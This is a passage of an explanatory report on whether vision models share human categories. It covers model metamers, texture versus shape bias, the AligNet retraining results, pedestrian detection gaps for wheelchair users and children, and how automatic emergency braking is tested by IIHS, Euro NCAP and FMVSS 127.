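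Training vision models to resist adversarial examples made their metamers easier for people to recognise, though still harder than photographs. But among models trained this way, the more resistant ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers, so the training must have helped in some way other than by increasing resistance.

Other networks usually failed to recognise the late-stage metamers too, so most of what these images reveal is specific to one network rather than shared by all machines. Comparing two networks' answers may therefore expose an image that only one of them classifies as a dog, but it is a weaker defence against adversarial examples, which often fool several networks at once.

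Feather and colleagues point out that people might also have their own metamers, which nobody can produce without measuring a person's brain activity in similar detail. They think this is unlikely to explain the gap, because changing a network's training or design reduced it. They also note that passing the test proves little, since a program that only copied its input would pass.

A car's camera will almost never record images like these metamers, so they are little help in estimating how often a detector will fail on the road. They are better evidence that the network's category includes many images that people would exclude, which a test set of ordinary photographs would not reveal.

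### Is it texture or shape?

A popular explanation for such differences is that networks rely on texture while people rely on shape. Makino and colleagues mention it as a possible reason for their result on soft tissue lesions. The explanation became widely known through a 2019 experiment in which Robert Geirhos and other researchers showed convolutional networks pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The networks mostly named the object that the texture came from.

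Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this reading. They argue that the borrowed textures also contained colours and pieces of shape, such as parts of an object's outline. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave networks more of it to detect. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to look for shapes.

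Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of making two cues compete. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up smaller parts, which they call local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted 800 pictures into 16 categories. The table shows how much of their original accuracy remained.

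| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Disrupting local shape did by far the most damage to the basic ResNet-50's performance, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Modern training removed much of this dependence without changing the network's basic design, and CLIP was closest to people.

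However, the experiment removed more shape than texture. By the researchers' measures, smoothing at nearly the same setting left about 52 percent of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only 18 percent of the shape. Shuffling also creates new edges between the pieces. A bigger drop in accuracy after shuffling is therefore partly to be expected. The comparison between people and networks is more reliable because both saw the same pictures. When texture was reduced, people lost 2 percent of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20 percent, so this network does depend on texture more than people do.

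The two experiments are compatible because a network may follow texture when texture and shape point to different classes, but still recognise most ordinary objects when texture is weak. Reliance on texture also does not explain why people find the metamers unrecognisable. Feather and colleagues tested networks trained on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, and people found these networks' metamers just as hard to recognise.

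Results from everyday photographs may not apply to medicine either. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five collections of medical images and found that removing colour considerably reduced performance on most of them, but not on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Disrupting shape generally mattered less than it did for everyday photographs. Doctors also use colour when they examine skin or tissue samples, so relying on it does not necessarily make the networks different from doctors. Testing this would require giving doctors the same altered images.

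### Choosing the odd one out

The experiments with altered images measure what a classifier needs to give the right answer, but not how it relates the categories to each other, such as whether it places a lizard closer to a dog or to a fern. *Representational alignment* is the degree to which a model and people treat the same things as similar. Researchers often measure it with the odd-one-out task.

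Suppose the three pictures are of a green lizard, a dog and a fern. Most people would probably pick the fern, because the other two are animals. A network does not choose directly, so researchers take the list of numbers with which it represents each picture and calculate the similarity of each pair. They multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. The picture left out of the most similar pair is the odd one out. If the network represents mainly colour and texture, the similarities might look like this:

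| Pair | Similarity | Odd one out | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and fern | 2 | Dog | 67% |
| Lizard and dog | 1 | Fern | 24% |
| Dog and fern | 0 | Lizard | 9% |

Raising e to the power of each similarity and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities. Researchers can use these to compare how certain people and networks are, as well as what they choose.

Much of this research uses THINGS, a collection of data on 1,854 objects. Shown pictures of three objects at a time, 12,340 people made 4.7 million choices about which was the odd one out. People often disagree, so even an ideal model could match only about 67 percent of the choices, compared with 33 percent for random guessing.

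*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research, including a 2023 study by Muttenthaler and others, on what makes models align with people. A network's architecture made no significant difference, but its training data and objective did. Models that learned from images with text, or from large and varied collections, matched people's choices better than models trained only on ImageNet.

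### The same choice for different reasons

A single alignment score does not show why a network agrees with people. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) therefore breaks similarity down into separate properties. It uses the human choices from THINGS and 20 million simulated choices by VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on 24,102 pictures of the same objects.

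The researchers then used a program to find a small set of dimensions that could predict people's choices, and another set for the network's. Each object has a weight of zero or more on every dimension, and two objects are similar if they have high weights on the same dimensions. The program found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16. The researchers interpreted each dimension by looking at the pictures with the highest weights on it, which might all show food or all show round things.

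Two experts rated whether each dimension reflected meaning, appearance or both. Most of the human dimensions reflected meaning, while the network's dimensions more often reflected appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks also emphasized appearance more than people did, although this emphasis was weaker in CLIP.

Dimensions that seemed to match could still differ. For example, one dimension in each set seemed to stand for animals. The human dimension consistently gave animals high weights, but the network's gave very low weights to some animals and high weights to some cages and wire mesh. Pictures of animals often include a cage, so this may be another category that includes the surroundings.

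Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time and recalculated the probability of each choice. People and the network often chose the same picture but relied on different dimensions. For example, a network might group a lizard with a crocodile because both have scaly skin, while people group them because both are reptiles. People and the network would then choose differently if the third picture were a scaly handbag.

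Part of the difference may come from the task. People asked which picture is different have time to think about what the objects are, while VGG-16 learned only to name them. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people may also rely heavily on appearance when they recognise an object at a glance. The results therefore show that the network lacks much of what people know about objects, but they do not show that people use this knowledge to spot a pedestrian.

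### Retraining networks on human judgements

Muttenthaler and colleagues tried to add the missing structure with a method called AligNet. The 4.7 million human choices cover only one picture per object, and training directly on them usually made networks worse at other tasks. The researchers therefore used the choices to adjust one large model, which then produced many more examples:

1. They started with SigLIP, a model trained on images with text, and learned a simple transformation of its representations that better predicted the human choices. This raised its agreement with people on THINGS from 44 to 62 percent. The result was the "teacher".
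2. They used the teacher's representations to sort ImageNet photographs into 500 groups.
3. They drew ten million sets of three pictures, two from one group and one from another, and used the teacher to calculate the probability of each choice.
4. They retrained other networks, the "students", to produce similar probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

To test the student models, the researchers collected new choices from 473 people. Some sets had pictures of three very different things, some had three pictures from the same category, and some had two from one category and one from another. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, a preprint of the study (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), gives more detailed results. The table shows how often two students agreed with the majority of people. The "teacher only"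 column is for students that copied SigLIP without the human judgements.

| Pictures | Student | Before | Teacher only | AligNet | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very different things | ViT-B | 36% | 56% | 68% | 62% |
| Very different things | DINOv2 | 57% | 49% | 69% | 62% |
| Same category | ViT-B | 46% | 57% | 60% | 66% |
| Same category | DINOv2 | 58% | 55% | 62% | 66% |
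| Two from one category | ViT-B | 89% | 92% | 94% | 89% |
| Two from one category | DINOv2 | 90% | 88% | 93% | 89% |

A student model can exceed the agreement among people because the researchers compared it with the majority answer, from which individual people often differ. The gains were largest when the things being compared were very different from one another. Before retraining, ViT-B represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, and afterwards as similar to other animals. The students' uncertainty also became more human-like, and they tended to be less certain about sets on which people took longer to decide.

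Newer general-purpose models need less correction. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that works with text and images, reached 61 percent on very different things without such retraining.

### Do the gains carry over to pedestrians and tumours?

AligNet also improved performance on tasks other than judging similarity. When networks had to learn new classes from one labelled picture per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

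The most relevant result for safety comes from BREEDS, a test in which the training and test pictures show different subgroups of a class. For example, a network might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. AligNet improved the results of every kind of network on all four versions of the test. A detector that has learned "pedestrian" from people on foot faces a similar problem when it has to detect someone in a wheelchair, so the method could plausibly help there too.

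But there are reasons for caution. The benchmarks that Muttenthaler and colleagues describe contain things like birds, flowers, pets, cars and scenes, and most require one label for a whole picture. A pedestrian detector also has to find small or partly hidden people. On blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged photographs, accuracy rose by 1.8 points on average, but the SigLIP students got slightly worse. The researchers do not expect the method to help when damage to the image causes the mistake, which is common for a car at night or in rain.

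The human judgements also account for only part of the improvement in learning from single pictures. Most of it remained when students copied the teacher without the judgements, and adding them produced a further gain that was small but statistically significant. The judgements may matter more for new subgroups, because some students did better than the teacher on one version of BREEDS.

*When AI “thinks” like us* (2025), a summary of the project by the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, mentions a relative improvement of up to 93.5 percent in broad similarity judgements and no loss in performance. The 93.5 percent figure comes from a network whose score rose from 35 to 69 percent, so it started at about the level of guessing. The claim of no loss in performance is too strong, given the results on damaged photographs.

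For medical images, it matters whose judgements a network learns from. Participants in THINGS judged everyday objects. In tests within a single category, agreement with people improved for animals and cars but not for fruit, furniture or vegetables, possibly because THINGS contains fewer of these. Most people would find a melanoma and a harmless dark mole very similar, and a network that learned this would be less useful. Developers of a skin cancer classifier would probably need judgements from dermatologists, and even these would include their mistakes. Muttenthaler and colleagues write that perfect alignment may not always be desirable, because human judgement is flawed.

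A car might benefit more from ordinary people's judgements, since nearly everyone can tell a person from a post. AligNet improved broad distinctions most, and the distinction between a person and an object is a broad one. A test on road scenes could show whether retraining makes a car less likely to confuse the two, if it gave separate results for groups such as wheelchair users and people lying down.

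### Where people and networks look

Eye tracking offers a more direct comparison for street scenes. In *Visual Perception of Obstacles*, Kyriakides, Thoma and colleagues recorded where 35 university students looked while searching 20 photographs of pavements for obstacles such as holes, parked vehicles, traffic cones and crowds. The study concerns dangers to people on foot and does not test how a car detects pedestrians.

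The researchers trained seven networks to classify the obstacles. For each photograph, they used Grad-CAM to produce a heatmap of the areas that contributed most to the network's score for the correct class. They combined the students' gazes into a similar map, divided both maps into 196 squares and added up the differences in brightness. The maps from ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, were closest to the students' on average. Those from Swin-B, also a vision transformer, were the furthest away, so using a transformer is not enough to make a network rely on the areas people look at.

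The study used only two photographs of each obstacle, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study. The researchers compared the networks with the combined map of all the students, so it is unclear how much one student typically differed from another. The measure also depends on how bright and spread out a heatmap is. A blurry spot in the middle of every picture might score well if the obstacles are usually in the middle.

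Gaze and heatmaps also record different things. People can look at an object without using what they see, and they can notice things at the edge of their vision. A heatmap shows which areas of an image affect a network's score but not which property of those areas matters, so it could highlight a wheelchair user when the network is responding to the pavement between the wheels. Makino and colleagues' method of blurring the marked areas would be a better test for pedestrian detectors. Researchers could blur or cover the places where drivers look when they recognise a pedestrian, then check whether the detector and the drivers miss the same people.

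## Which pedestrians are missed and what official tests show

An overall score can hide a detector's poor performance on one group of pedestrians, as it did for collapsed lungs without a chest drain. Suppose a test set contains 980 standing adults and 20 wheelchair users.

| | Number | Detection rate | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing adults | 980 | 98% | About 20 |
| Wheelchair users | 20 | 60% | 8 |
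| All pedestrians | 1,000 | 97.2% | About 28 |

The detector is 20 times as likely to miss a wheelchair user as a standing adult, yet its overall detection rate is less than one percentage point below its rate for standing adults. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would prefer a detector that found 99.3 percent of standing adults and no wheelchair users, because that detector's overall rate would be higher, at 97.3 percent.

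Reporting a separate detection rate for wheelchair users helps only if the test data includes enough of them. If a detector finds 12 of 20 wheelchair users, its true rate could plausibly be from about 39 to 78 percent. Measuring the rate to within five percentage points takes about 370 wheelchair users. If they make up 2 percent of pedestrians, a team that labelled whoever passed by would need more than 18,000 pedestrians to get that many.

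Wheelchair users also differ from one another, as do their wheelchairs. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) provides 467 photographs for testing whether a program can tell different wheelchair configurations apart. It is meant to help automated vehicles take wheelchair users on board, so it does not measure how often detectors miss them in the street. Figures on how often this happens seem to be scarce, and the 60 percent in the example is invented.

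### Gaps in research detectors

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), by Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern, compared how well detectors found people with lighter and darker skin in pictures taken from cars. The detectors did better on people with lighter skin, and neither the time of day nor partly hidden bodies explained the difference.

By contrast, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four datasets and found that performance was balanced overall across skin tones. The clearest gap was in age, with significantly worse results for children. Results also differed significantly between men and women at night, which the study connects with women's safety after dark.

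The two results on skin tone may both be correct. The studies used different detectors and pictures, and similar overall results for lighter and darker skin can hide a gap in some conditions. Labellers can judge skin tone only when they can see enough skin, so such comparisons probably leave out many distant and poorly lit people, who are the hardest to detect.

More recent work also analyses misses by pose and by which parts of the body are hidden, factors that don't depend on who the person is. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) does this for detectors trained on CityPersons. These detectors may do badly on people who are sitting or lying down partly because the dataset's categories leave such people out.

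### Height, distance and darkness

A gap in detection rates between two groups does not show what causes it. A person's height in a picture is proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera, so a child 1.2 metres tall at 30 metres is as many pixels tall as an adult 1.8 metres tall at 45 metres. A detector that has trouble with small figures will therefore miss more children than adults at the same distance, even if it has no trouble with children's proportions or movements.

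Researchers can check whether size explains the gap by comparing children and adults who are equally tall in the picture. If the gap disappears, a sharper camera would probably help more than extra training pictures of children. Even if size is the cause, children are still at greater risk because the car has less time to react to them. If it detects an adult at 45 metres and a child only at 30, it loses 15 metres, or about one second at 50 km/h.

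If one group appears in night pictures more often than another, overall detection rates can show a gap even when the detector treats both groups alike, or hide a real one. Suppose a detector finds 95 percent of both men and women by day and 75 percent of both at night. If 20 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men in a dataset appear in night pictures, the detector finds 91 percent of the women and 87 percent of the men overall. Comparing people in the same light removes this effect. The gap between men and women in *Bias Behind the Wheel* appeared within the night pictures, so it cannot be explained by one group appearing at night more often, though differences in clothing, height or distance still might explain it.

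### From research detectors to cars on the road

These studies tested publicly available detectors on still images. Cars on sale run their manufacturers' own software on a stream of images, often combined with radar, and can detect a person in one image after missing them in the previous one. If a detector missed a wheelchair user in 40 percent of images and the misses were unrelated, it would miss the same person five times in a row only about 1 percent of the time. But if something about the person causes the miss, the detector is likely to miss them again in the next image. When a research detector misses some pedestrians more often than others, that is a reason to test cars for the same problem, but its miss rate can't be used to estimate how often cars fail.

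The best evidence about cars in use comes from crash records. Many new cars have *automatic emergency braking* (AEB), which brakes without the driver when a collision seems likely, and many of these systems also respond to pedestrians. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) cites earlier research which found that such systems reduced pedestrian crashes reported to the police by 27 percent overall, but had no benefit on unlit roads at night. Nearly three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in the dark.

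The 27 percent figure covers all pedestrians together, so it can't show whether children or wheelchair users benefit as much as other people.

### Reflective clothing that stopped cars from braking

Kidd and Spivey tested whether clothing and street lighting that help drivers see pedestrians also help braking systems detect them. They ran the experiment for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, with three 2023 models: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester.

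Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h (25 mph) in the dark while an adult mannequin crossed from the near or the far side. The mannequin wore one of four outfits:

- black clothing
- white clothing
- black clothing with a reflective running jacket
- black clothing with reflective strips, 3 centimetres wide, on the limbs and major joints

The strips help drivers because people readily recognise the way a walking person's joints move, even if they can see little else. The researchers tested each outfit with no street lighting, at 10 lux and at 20 lux, the level US guidelines recommend at crosswalks. The cars used low beams, except in extra tests with high beams and black clothing. The table shows the percentage of their speed that the cars lost before reaching the mannequin, and 100 percent means the car avoided it.

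| Clothing and light | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no street lighting, low beams | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black, no street lighting, high beams | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Black, 20 lux | Slowed | 84% | 100% |
| White | Slowed with street lighting | 34% on average | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% at every light level | 53% to 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | 0% at every light level | 0% at every light level | 100% in all trials but one |

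Across all conditions, the CR-V hit the mannequin in 84 percent of its trials, the CX-5 in 88 percent and the Forester in 2 percent, so an average would not be representative of any of the three cars.

Kidd and Spivey do not know why two of the systems did not respond to the strips. They suggest that the software may process strips on black clothing as separate pieces instead of a whole person. The CX-5's results fit this suggestion. Without street lighting, it slowed more for the reflective jacket than for plain black clothing, so brightness alone probably does not explain why it did not respond to the strips. The CR-V did not respond to the jacket or the strips, so its problem could be brightness, shape or both.

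Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the cars that did not respond to the strips had radar. Because radar does not depend on visible light, the software in that car may have needed the camera to recognise a person before it would brake.

The experiment was small, and the researchers did not test for statistical significance. But when a car did not respond in any trial with a particular outfit, chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers also did not test the clothing that road workers usually wear, which has reflective strips on bright fluorescent material and might be easier for the software to recognise. In IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls it "untenable" that clothes people wear for safety may make them harder for these systems to recognise.

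The results show that making a person easier for people to see can make them harder for a machine to recognise. This is no reason for pedestrians to stop wearing reflective clothing, since avoiding them is still mostly up to drivers.

### What Euro NCAP tests

Euro NCAP, a European organisation that publishes safety ratings for new cars, also tests pedestrian braking with mannequins. Manufacturers can sell a car without a good rating, but many buyers pay attention to it. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), in force in late 2026, requires an adult mannequin about 1.8 metres tall and a child mannequin about 1.15 metres tall, both with moving limbs. The international standard ISO 19206-2 specifies what they must look like to a car's sensors.

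| Situation | Target and speed | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the near side | Adult, 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day, and night with streetlights |
| Crossing from the far side | Adult, 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day, and night with streetlights |
| Crossing from behind parked cars | Child, 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day and night |
| Walking ahead in the same direction | Adult, 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h for braking, 50–80 km/h for warnings | Day, and night without streetlights |
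| Crossing a road that the car turns into | Adult, 5 km/h | 10–25 km/h | Day |

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions* (2026) describes other tests that place a standing or moving child behind a reversing car, or a standing child in front of a car creeping forward.

Manufacturers predict how their car will do at each combination of speed and point of impact, and a laboratory checks a random selection. This makes it hard to design a system that works only at a few known speeds. But a system could still work only for targets that look like the official ones, because the laboratory uses the same adult and child targets each time.

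Euro NCAP's rules give some credit for coping with variation, which they divide into "robustness layers". *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) allows laboratories to make the pedestrian walk faster or start closer to the road, and to add parked cars, poles, bollards, a second pedestrian or the headlights of an oncoming car. These conditions test whether a system can pick out the target in a busy street, but none of them changes the target's clothing or puts it in a wheelchair.

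There is no track test for the layer called "appearance", which includes pedestrians' unusual colours, accessories and shapes. Manufacturers submit evidence from real driving instead. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) requires at least three video clips, each three to five seconds long, in which the system correctly classifies pedestrians with these features. The template has fields for detection rates, but manufacturers may leave some fields empty, and Euro NCAP sets no minimum rate. Its stated aim is to judge whether a manufacturer has made a reasonable effort to validate the system.

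Three clips are weak evidence of reliability. A system that recognised only 60 percent of wheelchair users would still recognise three out of three randomly chosen users about 22 percent of the time. A manufacturer that chose its own clips could find three successes for almost any system.

The protocol's scoring rules also give appearance only about 0.11 of the 10 points available for pedestrians in the frontal tests, so a manufacturer has little to gain from doing better on it. The approach has one advantage over a track test, because the clips show real people.

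### The US standard and its moving deadline

The United States has a legal requirement as well as a rating. In 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) for new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds, or about 4.5 tonnes. These vehicles must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically for them at speeds of up to 45 mph, or 72 km/h (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). NHTSA estimated that the whole standard, which also covers collisions between vehicles, would save at least 360 lives a year.

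Cars must also avoid hitting a pedestrian test mannequin that crosses the road, stands in the car's lane or moves along it. In one test, the mannequin comes out from behind an obstruction. Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in this test. The text of the standard in the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations, refers to separate specifications for the mannequin, which describe an adult and a child, as in Europe.

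Large manufacturers currently have until 1 September 2029 to comply, and small ones have another year. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both dates by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The extension is still only a proposal, despite the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public has 60 days to comment, and the current dates apply until NHTSA adopts a final rule. A lawsuit by the car industry against the standard has been on hold since February 2025.

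NHTSA says it wants the delay because the technology has improved less than it expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

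Poor performance in low light supports both positions. It suggests that manufacturers need more time, but it also shows that without a binding standard they have not solved the problem, even though almost all new cars have some form of automatic braking.

Insurance Journal (2025) reports that NHTSA has also postponed adding pedestrian braking to the US government's consumer ratings, from the 2026 model year to the 2027 model year, after manufacturers complained that the agency had not published some of its test procedures.

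### What a pass with a mannequin shows

Anyone can see in daylight that a test mannequin is not a pedestrian, but a car has to treat it as one to pass the official tests. A car that classified pedestrians exactly as people do might fail if it braked only for people. Treating mannequins as pedestrians does little harm on the road, where they are rare and braking for one is usually safer than ignoring a person.

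The harder question is which real people the car will also brake for. At least three categories would be consistent with a perfect result:

- people of every kind, plus mannequins
- upright figures with a head, a torso and moving legs
- figures that closely resemble the official mannequins in their usual clothes

The categories overlap on the mannequin and most adults walking across a street, but they differ on wheelchair users, people lying in the road, and workers whose reflective strips break up the outline of the body. Repeating the same tests at more speeds would not show which category a car has learned, just as more pictures of cows in pastures could not show whether a model had learned "cow" or "animal shape on grass".

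Kidd and Spivey warn that standard mannequins may encourage manufacturers to design their systems too narrowly. This could happen without any cheating, because engineers who keep adjusting a system until it passes the test will tend to stop once it recognises the mannequin, whether or not it has improved for people who look different from it.

A pass is still good evidence about how a system responds to upright adults and children in ordinary clothes, under the lighting and at the speeds of the test. The mannequins are made to resemble people to cameras and radar, and the reduction in real crashes shows that braking systems respond to many real pedestrians. But a pass is weak evidence about how a system responds to people who look very different from the mannequin.

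A failed test is also hard to interpret, because a system that ignores a mannequin might brake for a real person. Changing one thing at a time largely solves this problem. In the IIHS experiment, the CX-5 slowed for a mannequin in plain black clothes but not for the same mannequin with reflective strips, so the use of a mannequin alone can't explain the difference. The car might still respond differently to a real person wearing the strips, for example because a person moves more naturally.

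Test organisations could use the same method for other groups. Kidd and Spivey recommend dressing the mannequin in clothes that change its visibility and apparent shape. A mannequin could also sit in a wheelchair, use a walking frame or lie on the ground. Thatcham Research's tests after the Tempe crash used a dummy pushing a bicycle, so unusual targets are feasible. If laboratories chose among many outfits and postures at random, as Euro NCAP already does with speeds, manufacturers would find it harder to design for one familiar mannequin.

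No set of mannequins can cover everyone, so recordings of real traffic would remain useful. Instead of showing three clips, a manufacturer could report how many wheelchair users its cars met and how many the system missed. If the system missed none of 300 independently chosen people, its true miss rate would probably be below 1 percent in similar conditions. Someone would have to find those people in the recordings without relying on the system's own detections, because these would leave out everyone it had missed.

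## Whether safety requires machines to share human categories

How closely a machine's categories need to match human ones depends on what happens where they differ. A car that brakes for mannequins as well as people does not share the human category "pedestrian", but this hardly makes it more dangerous. A car that brakes for people on foot but not for wheelchair users could kill someone because its category is too narrow.

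Some researchers consider a close match between human and machine categories a precondition for safe AI. In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue that machines and people need to agree on concepts before they can agree on values. One of their examples is a young child who believes a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The child and an adult may both want to share the juice fairly, but they will disagree about which shares are fair.

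For a machine with duties, the argument looks like this:

1. People state duties in human categories. For example, drivers must let *pedestrians* cross, and radiologists must report *malignant* lesions.
2. A machine acts on its own categories.
3. Where the two differ, the machine can break a duty while pursuing the right goal.
4. So a machine with the right goals is safe only if it also shares the human categories.

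The premises show that a difference between machine and human categories can lead to a broken duty, but not that every difference does, as the mannequin illustrates. They support only a narrower conclusion, that machines and people need to agree on the cases where a difference would change what the machine should do.

Rane and colleagues attribute the Tempe crash to the car not understanding that people cross streets outside crosswalks. The NTSB's record is less clear about the cause, and a system that remembered the woman's earlier positions would probably have saved her even if it did not share the human concept of jaywalking.

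### Standing in the bike lane

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) puts part of the argument into mathematical form. Its example is someone standing in a bike lane while waiting to cross a busy street. An observer who assumes that everyone recognises bike lanes might conclude that this person wants a bicycle to hit them.

Suppose one person in 20 overlooks the lane, one in 10,000 wants to be hit, and people in either group would stand there. Someone standing in the lane is then 500 times as likely to have overlooked it as to want to be hit. An observer who never considers that the person may have overlooked the lane is left with the much less likely explanation, that the person wants to be hit.

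The same mistake can occur in *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method by which a program infers people's goals from their behaviour. The program looks for a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person values it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of R given the path a person took is proportional to:

P(path | R) × P(R)

To calculate P(path | R), the program has to predict what someone with those goals would do. It usually assumes that the person knows T, the true probabilities of what each action leads to. Rane and colleagues instead assume that people plan with a simplified picture of the situation, T̃, which they call a *construal*. Their program infers the goals and the construal together, using:

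P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

They then ask how much can go wrong if a program ignores construals. One program infers how the person would behave while allowing for a construal, and another does so while assuming that the person knows T. The gap is the difference in total reward between these two ways of behaving on the real task, and it has an upper limit:

gap ≤ γ × Rmax / (1 − γ)² × D

- **γ** (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. At 0.9, it counts 90 percent as much.
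- **Rmax** is the size of the largest reward or penalty in a single step.
- **D** measures the person's worst misunderstanding. For each action in each situation, one adds up the differences between the true probabilities of what happens next and the probabilities in the person's construal. D is the largest of these sums. It is 0 if the person is right about everything and 2 if the person expects something that never happens.

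If γ is 0.9 and Rmax is 1, the fraction in the formula is 90, so a small misunderstanding with a D of 0.1 allows a gap of up to 9. If γ is 0.99, the fraction is 9,900. Misunderstandings can do more harm when later rewards matter more, because one wrong step can affect everything that follows.

The formula gives only an upper limit, so the actual gap may be smaller. The limit is also of little use when a misunderstanding is complete. With γ at 0.9 and Rmax at 1, total reward always lies between −10 and 10, so the gap can never exceed 20, but the formula gives a limit of 180 if D is 2. Rane and colleagues call the limit tight, which can be true only for small misunderstandings.

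### A maze with hidden shortcuts

Rane and colleagues use a story to show that the gap can arise in practice. Alice wants a cup of coffee and prefers a bakery, but it is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she does not know the building is unlocked, she goes to a fast food restaurant instead. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers fast food.

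The researchers turned this story into three mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Dark blue squares block the way, while light blue squares, called notches, let people through. The researchers simulated four people, one for each combination of favourite goal and knowledge of the notches. Two programs then inferred each person's favourite goal from their paths through the mazes. One program assumed that everyone knew about the notches, and the other also inferred whether each person did.

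The difficult case was the person who preferred pink but did not know about the notches. This person could reach the pink goal in only one maze and went to the yellow goal in the other two. The program that assumed everyone knew about the notches inferred with high confidence that the person preferred yellow, while the other program correctly inferred pink.

The researchers also showed the paths to 100 people and asked them the same questions. The table shows how many identified the favourite goal correctly. Guessing would give 50 percent.

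| | Prefers pink | Prefers yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Knows about the notches | 99% | 98% |
| Does not know about the notches | 70% | 98% |

The participants' answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the program that considered construals and at 0.76 with those of the other program. Each correlation was calculated from only four cases, so the share of correct answers in the difficult case is better evidence that people take construals into account.

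The experiment made this easier than it is in everyday life. Participants read in the instructions that notches can be hard to see and that a goal may seem inaccessible to someone who is not paying attention to them. The better program was also built with the relevant misunderstanding as one of the possibilities it considered. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this approach would not be enough in the real world, where a person could overlook countless more things.

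### From Alice to a pedestrian detector

In the maze, the program has the layout, which the simulated person does not know, but it incorrectly infers what the person wants. A pedestrian detector may instead misidentify who is in front of the car. The car does not have to infer that people dislike being hit, because engineers specify what it should do.

The argument therefore applies to a detector only if the car fulfils its duties to people solely through the classes it assigns them. In that case, a wheelchair user whom the detector does not count as a pedestrian gets none of the protection that pedestrians get. If another part of the car stops for wheelchair users anyway, the difference in categories may do no harm. That condition was nearly met in Tempe, where the predicted path depended on the class and Volvo's own emergency braking was off.

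The result about construals applies more directly when a car has to interpret what people are doing. Rane and colleagues give the example of a driver who starts to change lanes because they have not noticed a car in their blind spot. An automatic braking system should not infer that the driver wants to ram the other car. Similarly, if a car's software treats every pedestrian as having seen the car, it may predict that someone looking at a phone will stop at the kerb.

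### Avoiding things without naming them

One objection to the argument is that a car can avoid something without knowing what it is. Lidar and radar can measure where an object is and how fast it is moving, and a car that never hits anything solid will never hit a pedestrian. Such a car would not need categories that resemble human ones, or any categories at all.

This works well for objects that are already in the car's path or clearly moving into it, as the woman in Tempe was. But an object's past movement does not show what it could do next. A child standing at the kerb and a nearby post both have a speed of zero. If the child is two metres outside the car's path and starts walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second, they will reach it in about 1.4 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 20 metres in that time.

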